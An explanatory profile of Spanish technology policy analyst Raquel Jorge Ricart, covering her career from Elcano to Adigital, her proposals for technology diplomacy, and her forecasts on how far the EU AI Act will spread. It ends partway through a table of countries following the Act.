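# Raquel Jorge Ricart on AI Regulation, Technology Diplomacy and European Digital Policy

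## Who is Raquel Jorge Ricart, and what is the policy background to her work?

Raquel Jorge Ricart is a Spanish technology policy analyst. She writes in Spanish and English about the European Union's digital rules, its investment in technology, and how it deals with other countries on both. She became known for her work at the Elcano Royal Institute (Real Instituto Elcano), a think tank in Madrid, and now heads European affairs for Adigital, an association that represents more than 500 companies in Spain's digital economy. Much of her writing is about technology diplomacy, meaning foreign policy that treats digital technology as a separate field with its own strategy, staff and envoys. She also writes often about the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence.

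### Studies and early career

Jorge Ricart took a double degree in sociology and in political science and public administration at the University of Valencia and Université Paris X in Nanterre. She then took a master's in international relations and African studies at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, according to the European University Institute's *Raquel Jorge Ricart*. After that she went to Washington on a Fulbright fellowship, a US government scholarship, and took a second master's in security policy, with a specialism in technology, at George Washington University's Elliott School.

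Her biographies give few dates. European Leadership Network's *Raquel Jorge-Ricart*, from her time in Washington, lists policy projects at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and at a science policy institute in her university. The projects dealt with cybersecurity and 5G, the mobile network standard that the United States and China were then disputing. She was already collaborating with Elcano by then. The earliest dated publication on Elcano Royal Institute's *Raquel Jorge Ricart* is a September 2020 commentary, written with É. Chivot, on the EU's approach to 5G and its implications for relations with the United States. In May 2021 DigitalES (2021), a Spanish technology industry association separate from Adigital, had her speak on the Commission's digital plan for 2030 and introduced her as a sociologist and political scientist specialising in foresight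 and digital policy. She had also worked on foresight, the structured study of possible futures, at Development Initiatives, a British consultancy.

She also helped the Spanish Foreign Ministry plan a National Strategy on Technology and Global Order, under a technical assistance contract. Elcano describes the strategy as Spain's first approach to the subject. According to CEPS's *Raquel Jorge Ricart*, she worked on it during the consultation and negotiation phase. Her later assessments of Spain's progress in technology diplomacy, and her 2021 argument for a Spanish technology ambassador, therefore concern a policy she helped prepare.

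At Elcano she became the analyst in charge of technology and international affairs. She also led a working group on the EU's technology foreign policy at the European Cyber Agora, a forum on cyber policy, according to Encompass' *Raquel Jorge*. For a time she was both an Elcano analyst and project lead of the Global Initiative on the Future of the Internet at the European University Institute in Florence, according to INCIBE's *Raquel Jorge*, a speaker's note from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The initiative promotes the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a 2022 statement in which the EU, the United States and other governments committed to an open internet. The EU's diplomatic service and the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, jointly funded the project. She has also mapped national AI strategies for the Commission as an outside expert and trained EU diplomats.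 So even while working at a think tank, she had ties to the institutions whose policies she was assessing.

### The move from Elcano to Adigital

Her main post is now at Adigital, where she is director for European affairs and head of the Brussels office. She is also an associate research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and remains a non-resident fellow at Elcano. She has an unpaid seat until 2027 on the advisory council of CDTI, the Spanish public agency that finances innovation.

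Through Adigital, she has two roles at DIGITALEUROPE, the European technology industry's trade association, which represents more than 45,000 companies, according to the European Commission's *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*. Adigital's annual report, *Memoria anual 2025*, names her as vice-chair of DIGITALEUROPE's working group on investment and innovation and as the first chair of its Executive Policy Advisory Committee. Adigital also has its Brussels office in DIGITALEUROPE's building, and DIGITALEUROPE (2026) lists Adigital's chief executive, César Tello, on its board.

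Jorge Ricart joined Adigital between late 2023 and June 2025, probably towards the end of that period. Adigital's *Memoria anual 2023* lists her as an Elcano analyst among the speakers at a debate on the future of European digitalisation, which Adigital and the news outlet Euractiv held during Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023. She is not among the 25 people on the staff pages of Adigital's *Memoria anual 2024*, which the association completed after March 2025, though a staff list can lag behind events. By June 2025 CEPS was introducing her as Adigital's director for European affairs.

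Jorge Ricart wrote her publications up to the end of 2023 as a think-tank analyst, and most likely those of 2024 too. She wrote those published since June 2025 while representing companies, even where they appear under the name of Elcano or CEPS. She could have written those from the first months of 2025 in either role.

The author's note under an article is not a reliable record of the positions Jorge Ricart held when she wrote it. Jorge Ricart (2024), *Triple strategy for the revised technological policy of the European Union*, appeared on the Spanish site Agenda Pública three days before the European elections of June 2024. The note beneath it now gives her Adigital title and the DIGITALEUROPE committee, which she did not chair until 2025. Somebody has plainly updated the note, and a reader today could easily take the article for an industry text.

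She now speaks for the interests represented by Adigital, whose board includes public policy or government affairs directors from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix and IBM, alongside Spanish companies such as Telefónica and Cabify. Its wider membership is more mixed and includes banks, retailers, a consumer organisation and a few charities. In October 2025 the association presented a proposal in the European Parliament for simplifying EU digital regulation. It had also called for a cost-benefit analysis of every new law.

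Her support for simpler rules probably predates her job at Adigital, though, so her employer may not explain it. In the June 2024 article, probably written while she was still at Elcano, she wanted the next five years to go into applying existing digital laws in a simplified and coordinated way, with guarantees for people's rights, and she expected few new laws. This is only one article, but its position is close to the one Adigital took to Parliament sixteen months later.

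### What she publishes

The Elcano Royal Institute, which credits Jorge Ricart with 49 articles, is a private foundation set up in 2001 that studies international affairs from a Spanish point of view. Ministries and large companies are represented on its board of trustees. It is a policy institute rather than a university department, and it publishes mainly for officials, diplomats, executives and journalists.

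For Elcano she writes short analyses, known by the Spanish initials ARI, and more detailed working papers and policy papers. The ARIs, which include her 2021 paper on a new technology foreign policy for Spain and the EU, set out a policy problem and usually end in recommendations. Outside Elcano she has written for the press and for magazines such as *Telos*, which published her essay on digital borders in 2021. Several of her texts have co-authors, and the views in those belong to both writers. This includes her industry work with Íñigo Alfonso Imízcoz, the main essay of Adigital's *El relato de Spain Digital Week 2025*, an account of a week of meetings in Brussels.

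Talks make up a large part of her output. At Elcano they included events on a digital partnership between the EU and Japan in 2022 and on South Korea's economic security in 2024. Her audience has since shifted towards business. Esade's *Economic security and tech sovereignty have become priorities for the European Union* reports that, speaking for Adigital at a conference on company boards, she advised directors to review supplier contracts and subsidiaries in third countries and to strengthen their public affairs departments. Little of this output is original empirical research. She works mostly from official documents, published figures and her own experience of negotiations, so her claims are best tested against what governments and companies later did.

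### How the EU makes a law

Most of the laws she discusses went through the same procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal and sends it to the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each amends the draft, and both must approve an identical text before it becomes law. Approval in the Council normally requires at least 15 governments that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council meet privately with the Commission to settle their differences, in sessions called trilogues.

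The Council presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and Spain held it from July to December 2023. The country that holds it chairs most ministers' meetings and the working groups of national officials beneath them. It also drafts compromise texts and negotiates with Parliament on behalf of all 27 governments. It needs a mandate from the others, so it cannot simply push through its own preferences. But it controls the agenda, the pace and much of the wording, which can be decisive for a law that is nearly finished.

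After the final vote, national administrations still have much to do. Member states must pass national laws to carry out a directive. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state but still needs authorities to enforce it. Spain set up AESIA, an agency in A Coruña, to supervise artificial intelligence. In June 2024 Jorge Ricart counted more than 50 digital laws that the EU still had to put into practice. She expected the AI Act and the EU's revised regulation on electronic identity to require a combined total of over 60 implementing acts at national level.

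### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do, and the duties rise with the risk. There are four levels.

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses outright. An example is social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in some unrelated area of life.
- **High risk.** Companies may sell these systems but must first meet a long list of requirements, among them checks on the training data, record-keeping and a way for people to step in. Software that ranks job applicants falls here.
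- **Limited risk.** The main duty is openness. A company that runs a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and most other everyday software carry no new obligations of substance.

The high-risk level covers two groups of systems, which have different dates. The first group consists of uses that the Act lists by name, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The second is AI inside products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices or lifts. General-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, have separate rules outside the four levels. Adigital says it took part in drawing up the code of practice for these models.

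| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal under Spain's presidency |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The bans begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
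| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to amend the Act |
| July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the listed uses (first planned for August 2026) |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products (first planned for August 2027) |

The amendment was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission presented on 19 November 2025 to simplify its rules on data, cybersecurity and AI. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, called it a first major step towards a clearer rulebook but asked whether it could keep that promise. The delay was partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were running late and some member states had not yet appointed their authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first high-risk duties would have begun, according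 to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month in The National Law Review.

Anything Jorge Ricart wrote about the Act before November 2025 therefore assumed a timetable that has since changed. The most demanding part of the law does not yet apply to anyone, so nobody knows from experience what it costs companies or how well it protects people.

### The Brussels effect and open strategic autonomy

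The term "Brussels effect" comes up throughout Jorge Ricart's work. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined it for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because of the size of its market. Companies that want European customers often find it cheaper to follow the European rule everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Jorge Ricart's forecast of the AI Act's influence abroad is in effect a forecast of how strong the Brussels effect will be for AI.

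Open strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of being able to act without critical dependence on others while staying open to trade. The word "open" is meant to address the worry that autonomy could become a euphemism for protectionism, but people disagree about how much openness the policy allows. Companies also use the phrase. When the United States threatened tariffs in 2025, Adigital called for progress towards open strategic autonomy in its response.

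## What does she want technology diplomacy to do?

Jorge Ricart set out her case for technology diplomacy in *Hacia una nueva línea de acción exterior tecnológica en España y Europa* (February 2021), and her later papers build on it. She wrote it mainly for the Spanish government, which was then preparing a strategy on technology and the global order. The English version, the Elcano Royal Institute's *Towards a new technology foreign policy line in Spain and the EU*, extends the argument to other medium-sized European countries and the EU.

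In *Technology diplomacy for the digital era*, Manuel Muñiz, the secretary of state who announced the Spanish strategy, also called for new instruments in foreign ministries and new skills among diplomats. Technology diplomacy is still a rather loose term. In *Geopolitics and Technology*, Vera (2026) reviewed several definitions and concluded that techno-diplomacy serves both foreign policy goals and the regulation of strategic technologies.

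### Why technology should have its own line of foreign policy

The 2021 paper starts by criticizing how most governments handle technology within other branches of diplomacy, leaving data flows to trade officials, for example, and cyberattacks to security officials. Jorge Ricart thinks the subject has become too broad for those branches, and that dividing the work among them leaves a country without a common position.

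She includes companies in her explanation because a private firm may know before an embassy does that a government has cut off the internet on election day. A European company that plans to invest abroad also wants to understand the country's technology politics as well as its market. She also blames slow or divergent responses to events on divided responsibility in Brussels, where the EU's competition and single market commissioners managed most digital policy at the time. Spain had already dealt with a similar problem at home in November 2020, when it put its response to disinformation campaigns under the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister.

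Most of her evidence that Europe was losing out comes from China's contracts abroad. Huawei had won a $172.5 million smart city project with Nairobi, Kenya's capital, that included support for 5G. China had also invested more than $17 billion since 2013 in its Digital Silk Road, a programme of fibre-optic cables, e-commerce and data centres in other countries. In 2020 the EU had ranked digital transformation second among its priorities for Africa, but Jorge Ricart feared that it would still fall behind there.

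These figures show that China was selling and building a great deal, but not that Europe lost the business because it lacked diplomats. Price or cheap credit could explain the Nairobi contract equally well, and Jorge Ricart does not compare the bids. The Spanish version is more careful on this point than the English one. In it, she rates Europe as weak in economic diplomacy but fairly good in political diplomacy, since Brazil, India and South Africa had declined to back China and Russia's proposed code of conduct for how states behave online.

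She is less consistent about what a separate line of foreign policy means. In the 2021 paper she wrote that technology is no longer a cross-cutting issue. In July that year, in the Elcano Royal Institute's *What is at stake for Spain*, a post on the new trade and technology council between the EU and the United States, she called it a cross-cutting issue and compared it to economic and human rights diplomacy. The two statements are compatible if she means, as her practical proposals suggest, that technology affects all of foreign policy but still needs a team responsible for it.

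### Vision, mandate and coordination

A Spanish strategy would need three things, she argued: a vision, a mandate and coordination.

She uses "vision" to mean a policy that has broad support and outlasts changes of government. It must also rest on what the country can do at home. Her targets for Spain's own digital transition include raising 5G coverage from 30% to 100% and having a quarter of companies use AI and big data. A government that met such targets would have something credible to offer abroad. She therefore gives a large role to the prime minister's foresight office, which would work out with ministries, regions and companies what future the country should prepare for.

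Spain's National Security Department, which reports to the prime minister, already mapped digital threats and planned for crises. But she found that Spain lacked a team to turn this work into positions its diplomats could defend in negotiations. She proposed giving the job to the Foreign Ministry's directorate for coherence, strategy and foresight, alongside a new technology ambassador.

At home, the directorate would have to coordinate with seven other departments and offices, from industry and science to defence policy. She also wanted more specialists abroad, in the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), and in its delegations to other countries and international organisations. Each delegation would choose its own subjects, such as submarine cables and 5G, or training local officials in digital government.

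She also wanted Spain to separate technology diplomacy from science diplomacy, which a government report had treated together. The two overlap in some areas, such as space policy. But in her view, science diplomacy cannot deal with military AI, the regulation of large technology companies or human rights online, and by 2021 both fields had become complex enough to need their own people.

### An ambassador, but not a Danish one

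Her model for the ambassador was Denmark, which created such a post in mid-2017. The Danish ambassador had offices in Copenhagen, Beijing and Silicon Valley, and worked with the country's embassies but carried out the mandate independently. The job involved building alliances in particular sectors, taking part in multilateral forums, and bringing companies and civil society together with governments. It covered subjects ranging from AI and data protection to digital taxation and terrorism online. Jorge Ricart thought having one person responsible for all of them gave a country credibility, even where different ministries handled them at home.

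She argued that Spain could not simply copy this. In 2020 it had created an ambassador on special mission for hybrid threats and cybersecurity. Ambassadors on special mission are usually independent but have few staff and little executive power. She thought a technology ambassador might start this way but should eventually have a permanent post and a large team, and should work alongside the cybersecurity ambassador, because security is only part of technology diplomacy.

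Spain's priorities would also differ from Denmark's. Spain has close relations with Latin America and the Caribbean and a strong interest in the Sahel, and it could offer other countries lessons on digital rights because it was drafting a national charter of those rights. Jorge Ricart asked for ethical rules that would still apply after the ambassador left office, since the ambassador would work so closely with companies.

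She proposed an EU special representative for global digital affairs, based in the EEAS. This person would coordinate the EU's position, monitor how the EU carried out its policies, and deal with agencies such as Europol and partners such as NATO. She wanted every member state's foreign ministry to appoint a counterpart.

### From envoys to partnerships

By 2022 she was writing more about what such diplomats should negotiate, and with whom. In *The EU and Japan*, Jorge Ricart (2022) observed that governments increasingly settled technology questions in small groups they chose themselves. Agreements made this way, outside universal bodies such as the UN, are called minilateral. For example, Australia, India, Japan and the United States agreed in 2021, through the Quad, to work together on technical standards, chip supply and 5G.

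She wanted the EU and Japan to use both small groups of countries and universal bodies. Small groups respond quickly to a specific problem, while universal bodies take a longer view, and she did not think the small groups could replace the larger ones. Her own examples of small groups had achieved little. Australia, Japan and the United States announced joint infrastructure investment in the Indo-Pacific in 2018, but the only technology project to come of it was an undersea cable for Palau. Its successor, the Blue Dot Network, was supposed to certify good infrastructure projects but had certified none by April 2021. A British plan for ten democracies to work together on 5G came to nothing.

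*The EU and Japan* ends with six proposals. She wanted the two sides to sign the digital partnership that the EU had proposed in September 2021, and to map the raw materials for which both might depend on the same countries. She also wanted them to coordinate in the Global Partnership on AI, which Japan was about to chair, and on technical standards at the International Telecommunication Union. She proposed that they explore pooling their aid to developing countries, preferring grants to loans, and use the ties that Spain and France have in Africa and Latin America.

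The EU and Japan launched their partnership two months later, in May 2022. CSDS (2025), a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes it as the EU's first and lists work on data, chips and undersea cables among the partnership's achievements. Japan's ambassador to the EU had already spoken in January of concluding the agreement, so Jorge Ricart's advice is very unlikely to have been decisive.

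In her June 2024 article, Jorge Ricart listed what the EU had set up with other countries since 2019: trade and technology councils with the United States and India; digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Singapore; a digital alliance with Latin American and Caribbean countries; and digital economy packages for individual countries, including Nigeria. She expected few additions before 2029, just as she expected little new legislation. The work would be to use the existing arrangements, check whether they had any effect, and strengthen the teams behind them in Brussels and the member states. She added that Spain still lacked a structured and coordinated strategy for technology diplomacy.

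In a working paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, published in January 2025, she turns this into a programme for the new Commission. The paper first appeared in December 2024 in a joint publication by PromethEUs, a group of southern European think tanks. She notes that the EU's emphasis had moved from open strategic autonomy to economic security, meaning protection against coercion, technology leakage and supply shocks. She sets four priorities.

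- The Commission's new vice-president for technology sovereignty, security and democracy, Henna Virkkunen, should make sure that the EU's internal digital policy and its dealings with other countries fit together. The Commission's AI Office should also have staff for technical cooperation with trusted partners, beyond talks about regulation.
- The EU should put into practice the conclusions on digital diplomacy that all 27 governments endorsed in July 2022. She wants training for diplomats and regional digital hubs in important EU delegations.
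- The EU should work more closely with candidate countries on telecoms, cybersecurity and digital identity, partly because they are exposed to disinformation and have vulnerable cables and data centres. Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, had neither a broadband strategy nor a national cybersecurity strategy.
- Member states should assess the risks in critical technologies and coordinate their response, with timelines and expected results.

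This programme does not include the special representative of 2021. Virkkunen's post overlaps with some of that role, but it is in the Commission, not the diplomatic service, and has a large domestic brief. Jorge Ricart also wanted the councils and partnerships to lead to joint investment. So far they had mostly produced exchanges of information, research links and early warnings of chip shortages.

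### Latin America and the Digital Alliance

Spain should find these ideas easiest to apply in Latin America. In 2021 Jorge Ricart used "comparative advantage" to describe subjects in which a country leads, such as digital rights, and discussed Latin America separately, under bilateral relations. The two are related, because Spain's ties to the region would give its ambassador partners for work in areas where Spain is strong. She suggested training programmes with allied countries there, on digital government or the protection of democracy.

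A year later she noted that China's Digital Silk Road was expanding in Latin America and that the EU still had no strategy for the region. She thought the EU could win trust because it gave grants, while China gave loans.

The EU-LAC Digital Alliance, launched in Bogotá in March 2023, filled part of that gap. In her June 2024 article and her working paper, Jorge Ricart mentions it only in lists of EU agreements. Her fuller remarks on Latin America predate the alliance. The facts that follow come from the EU institutions.

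EEAS's *About the EU-LAC Digital Alliance* describes the Alliance as an informal framework for cooperation, open to any country in either region. By January 2026 it had 24 Latin American and Caribbean members, which hold talks with the EU on digital policy and run joint projects. The EU and eight of its member states, including Spain, help fund these projects. The European Commission's *Global Gateway* (2023) put the initial contribution at €145 million. Later figures from the European Commission, EEAS (2025) and EEAS's *Alianza Digital UE-América Latina y el Caribe* (2026) are almost 50% higher.

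| Date | Total funding | Of which from the EU itself |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | €145 million | €50 million |
| July 2023 | €172 million | not stated |
| June 2025 | €176 million | €56 million |
| January 2026 | €214.5 million | €94.5 million |

By then, most of the Alliance's visible work had been meetings. The European Commission aims for at least 20 policy dialogues and lists 12 events up to September 2025, on subjects such as cybersecurity, data governance and AI. The Alliance is also extending BELLA, a fibre-optic network for research and education that runs under the Atlantic from Portugal to Brazil. The network already reaches Chile, Argentina, Ecuador and Panama, with Peru and four Central American countries next. Centres in Panama and Chile help countries in the region use data from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme.

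The business side is harder to judge because the Commission expects the Alliance's Digital Accelerator, which pairs large companies with start-ups, to create 50 joint ventures but doesn't say how many already exist. In May 2025, a paper from Fundación Carolina (2025), a Spanish foundation, was still calling for the two regions to consolidate and strengthen the Alliance.

Spain leads the work on data governance with Uruguay and is one of six countries leading on AI. This is close to the bridging role Jorge Ricart had in mind in 2022.

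### What Spain and the EU did next

González (2020), in *Exteriores espera presentar su estrategia tecnológica global a principios de 2021*, reported that Muñiz hoped to present the Spanish strategy in early 2021. More than three years later, Jorge Ricart said that Spain still had no coordinated strategy, so anything the ministry had produced in the meantime did not meet her standard.

The government returned to the subject in 2025 with *Spain's Foreign Action Strategy 2025-2028*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' strategy for the whole of foreign policy. One of its 125 actions is to create a national coordination mechanism for digital and technological diplomacy. This is close to what she had asked for, though by mid-2025 the government had not yet created it. The strategy also keeps the label she wanted the ministry to split, "scientific and technological diplomacy", but the section on it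 deals almost entirely with research and innovation. AI governance and digital rights are discussed elsewhere, so in substance the strategy partly makes the division she proposed.

It is less clear whether the government created the ambassador she proposed. In May 2021, three months after her paper, it appointed Ernesto de Zulueta Habsburgo-Lorena to a similar-sounding post, ambassador on special mission for digital transformation, through BOE's *Real Decreto 342/2021* (2021), a decree in the official gazette. José Miguel Corvinos Lafuente received the same title in September 2022, under BOE's *Real Decreto 744/2022* (2022). The full title refers to the digital transformation of the Foreign Ministry, which suggests a job modernising the ministry's own systems. The post also has the special-mission format that she considered too weak. None of the actions in the 2025 strategy creates a technology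 ambassador.

The EU moved closer to her position. Besides the 2022 conclusions on digital diplomacy, it opened an office in San Francisco to explain its digital laws, much as Denmark had gone to Silicon Valley. Its International Digital Strategy followed in June 2025 and, according to the EEAS, focuses on strengthening and widening partnerships. This partly matches her forecast a year earlier that the EU would make better use of its existing agreements, though she said less about adding new ones.

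### Do envoys help without industry behind them?

Every new envoy or alliance needs staff, meetings and agreed positions. If Europe has too few strong technology companies, its diplomats may do all this work and still have little to bargain with. Her own account of the Blue Dot Network shows that a framework can exist for years without delivering anything.

In 2021 she wrote that an EU special representative would reduce transaction costs between the EEAS and the member states, since putting one person in charge saves effort. That is plausible if the representative takes over work from others, but she does not say which officials would give up responsibilities. If none did, the post would add one more party to consult. The Digital Alliance is also a problem for her argument, because Spain obtained a leading part in it while, by her own account, it had no coordinated strategy. This suggests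 that existing ministries and agencies can do a good deal of this work.

Her answer on industry is stronger, because she does not present diplomacy as a substitute for it. In 2021 she argued that the EU had to make progress at home to be credible abroad. That July, when ministers wanted the EU to shape global norms as a regulatory power, she replied that "the referee does not score goals". By the time of the working paper, she was arguing that industrial weakness makes partners more necessary. She reasoned that no region can develop chips alone, so the EU should use its chip funding to work with trusted countries.

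The Alliance has €214.5 million for 24 countries and five fields of work. That is far less than China's $17 billion for the Digital Silk Road, although the two sums are not directly comparable because China's also covered other regions and a longer period. In 2022 Jorge Ricart pointed instead to Global Gateway, the EU's programme for infrastructure abroad, which has a budget of up to €300 billion for 2021 to 2027. That is a fairer comparison, although digital projects are only one part of the programme.

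## How far does she think EU rules on AI will spread?

Jorge Ricart gave her fullest answer in *Inteligencia artificial (i)*, a paper she wrote with Judith Arnal, a senior associate researcher at Elcano (Arnal and Jorge Ricart, 2023). In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, they predicted that the Brussels effect would be weaker for AI rules than for earlier EU laws.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* links to an earlier Brookings Institution article that also predicted a limited Brussels effect. The paper is more cautious than the Council of the EU, which it quotes as saying in 2024 that the AI Act "can set a global standard".

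### The advantage of regulating first

In the paper, Arnal and Jorge Ricart call the common joke that the United States invented AI, China copied it and the EU regulated it unfair, because it assumes that regulation and innovation are complete opposites. They offer no evidence on how the AI Act would affect innovation. In *The EU regulates, the US rules*, Ortega (2024) took a harsher view of Europe's position and wrote that "referees don't win games". Yet he attributed Europe's weakness to a drain of talent, an unfinished single market, scarce venture capital, a fragmented defence industry and a lack of large technology companies. None of these is a digital law, so his article supports Arnal and Jorge Ricart on this point, though he doubts that writing rules is enough.

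They argued that the EU gained by moving first, at least among countries with similar democratic values. One of their examples was the adequacy decision. Under EU data protection law, the Commission can decide that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without further safeguards. By October 2023 it had done this for 15 countries and territories, including Japan, South Korea, Argentina and the United Kingdom. The other example was an April 2023 statement in which the G7's technology ministers said that AI rules should be based on risk, as the EU's draft rules were.

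Neither example is much evidence about how AI laws will spread. An adequacy decision gives a government a reason to match European law. But the AI Act binds any provider whose AI reaches users in the EU, as Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, which argues that the Act burdens US companies. A Japanese company that sells AI in Europe must therefore comply regardless of Japanese law, so Japan's government gains less by copying the Act. The G7 statement didn't commit any government to pass a law, and a government can call even quite light rules risk-based.

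### Why AI would be different

Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* lists four uses of the term "Brussels effect", including EU law applying directly to foreign companies and other parliaments copying EU law. Arnal and Jorge Ricart write mostly about copying. They expected less of it because three large countries were taking other approaches.

China was regulating images, text and video separately, and the authors expected it to pass a general AI law within a few years. Its rules shared some features with Western ones, such as transparency duties, but China banned messages against the socialist system and allowed social scoring, which the EU was about to prohibit. India announced in April 2023 that it would not regulate AI, which they saw as an attempt to compete with China. Prime Minister Narendra Modi later used the G20 summit in New Delhi to call for a global framework for ethical AI,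 but they noted that ethics is not a legal basis.

The United States had no federal AI law, only five principles from the White House, a voluntary framework from its standards institute and some state initiatives, such as proposed rules for life insurers in Colorado. Arnal and Jorge Ricart still wanted the EU to try to bring the United States closer to its own approach through the AI working group of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council.

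Their argument explains why governments might not copy the Act, but it barely covers companies. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, many multinationals extended European data protection standards worldwide. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists conditions for this to happen. The EU must be able to design and impose strict rules, demand for the product must survive regulation, and companies must have a reason not to make separate versions. The last condition is doubtful for AI, because a company could add human checks to its hiring software in Europe and leave them out elsewhere.

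### What they feared from divergent rules

Arnal and Jorge Ricart warned of "deglobalising" consequences in the paper's title. They thought that even a country with strong rules would suffer if others had weak or undemocratic ones, and they described the harm on three levels.

- **Fundamental rights.** AI can help people who depend on care, but it can also violate the rights of workers or children. The authors did not want to make every country's rights identical, since that is a matter of national sovereignty. They hoped for an international regime of digital rights, comparable to those for trade or humanitarian law.
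- **Data and trade.** AI systems need data, and countries disagree about how it may cross borders. Japan proposed a system of "data free flow with trust" at the G20 in 2019. Most European and North American countries supported it, but India and South Africa refused. The authors wanted more legal certainty for companies, and rules precise enough for governments to follow trade flows and share what they learned with allies. They also worried about foreign access to sensitive European data.
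- **Global security.** Here they cited US controls on exports of advanced chips and related products to China.

The security argument is the weakest of the three. The export controls show that governments were intervening more, but rivalry between two countries led to those controls, and common AI rules would probably not have prevented them. The argument about data is more convincing because a company can face two incompatible sets of rules even when both governments mean well.

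Arnal and Jorge Ricart also thought that minilateral agreements, made between small groups of countries, were already splitting AI development and creating legal, political and economic uncertainty. In her 2022 paper on Japan, Jorge Ricart had been more positive about such groups, treating them as a useful addition to universal bodies.

It discusses four international forums without saying which should lead.

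The AI safety summit that Britain was about to hold gets the most attention. Supporters hoped it would produce minimum common rules, while critics feared that a selective guest list would lead to more deals among small groups of countries. Governments also disagreed about whether Britain should invite China, with Japan, the United States and the EU opposed. The authors reported both sides without choosing between them.

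They presented Modi's appeal at the G20 as India's bid to lead the debate. AI was also one of the themes behind the plan to add six countries to the BRICS, the group of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The United Nations was setting up its first advisory body on AI, partly because its secretary-general feared fragmentation and inequality between countries.

### Which risks the paper counts

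Arnal and Jorge Ricart gave the most space to jobs. They observed that earlier technologies had mainly displaced manual work, whereas AI affects the knowledge economy. Researchers like themselves, software engineers and bank staff who assess credit risk would notice a good deal of change, while a hairdresser would notice little.

They did not expect mass unemployment. Citing the International Labour Organization, they reported that AI would complement most jobs more than replace them, but that a quarter of clerical tasks were highly exposed. This would affect women more because women hold more clerical jobs. They acknowledged that such estimates were very uncertain. AI systems were also much weaker in 2023 than they are today. They wanted governments to train knowledge workers to use AI and retrain those who lost their jobs. They also wanted the productivity gains, since ageing countries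 will have fewer workers.

The paper also mentions transparency, false information, intellectual property and democratic values. It does not discuss the possible loss of human control over advanced AI, so it does not show what either author thinks about that risk.

### Her conversation with Anu Bradford

A month later, Jorge Ricart interviewed Bradford for Agenda Pública's *I worry that the Europeans and Americans are contributing* (2023). In their paper, Jorge Ricart and Arnal had written that Bradford's new book, *Digital Empires*, cast doubt on her earlier account of EU influence. In the interview, Bradford said that the Brussels effect was still working and that countries without the staff or expertise to write their own digital rules find it easier to imitate the EU's. India was more selective, copying parts of European privacy law but adding requirements to keep data in the country,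 which are closer to China's approach.

Bradford worried that the EU might export the wrong rules. If it used regulation to protect its own companies, she said, other countries would copy that too. She welcomed UN discussions on AI because they include poorer countries, but she did not expect an effective, binding global treaty.

Jorge Ricart mostly asked questions and did not say whether she agreed with Bradford about the Brussels effect. She thought the UN had lacked strong voices on AI and other digital issues. She also said that Global Gateway would succeed only if companies could carry out projects on the ground and become a real alternative to Chinese ones. She closed by saying that China, the United States and the EU had responsibilities at home as well as influence abroad, and asked how they would behave in wartime.

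### From writing laws to applying them

By June 2024, the EU had agreed the AI Act, and Jorge Ricart had turned to the backlog of more than 50 digital laws. She described the 60 or more implementing acts for the AI Act and the electronic identity regulation as national-level measures, though in EU law "implementing acts" usually means detailed rules from the Commission. She also cited an estimate that 25 industries, including chemicals, railways and hospitality, would have to do more legal work.

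She took simplification to mean applying these laws consistently, and she wanted public authorities to train technical and regulatory staff to do this. She cited the Council's May 2024 call for a full assessment of any new law's effects. She made it a condition that people's rights remain guaranteed, and she did not ask the EU to postpone or remove any duties.

Others have since asked for more. Adigital's *The Spanish Business Proposal for Regulatory Simplification* (2025) lists thirteen areas where the rules themselves need urgent review, though nothing shows that Jorge Ricart wrote it. Arnal, writing alone in *La propuesta de la Comisión Europea para la simplificación* (2026), called the Commission's plan a first correction, not an end point.

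The main objection to simplification is that it can weaken protection. De la Serna (2026) pointed out in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that when the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, it also delayed safeguards against AI tools used in employment and migration. A job applicant whom hiring software rejects in early 2027, for example, will not have those safeguards.

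Supporters of the amendment can reply that it did more than remove rules. The Spanish law firm ECIJA's *El Consejo da luz verde al Ómnibus Digital sobre IA* (2026) notes that it kept the risk-based approach, gave the Commission's AI Office a stronger role and banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban is a real gain, but it does nothing for the job applicant. Shared guidance and less paperwork meet the condition Jorge Ricart set for simplification in 2024. A delay is harder to defend because people go without the protection until it ends.

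### Who has followed the EU?

The forecast of a weaker effect has been largely accurate so far for governments. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) found that few countries were copying the Act. *Brave new world* (2026), a survey by the news agency AFP published in The Star, and *International Regulation* (2026), from the personal website AI Governance Handbook, report similar findings for the first half of 2026.

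| Country | Position | How close to the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Bringing the AI Act into national law | The same law |
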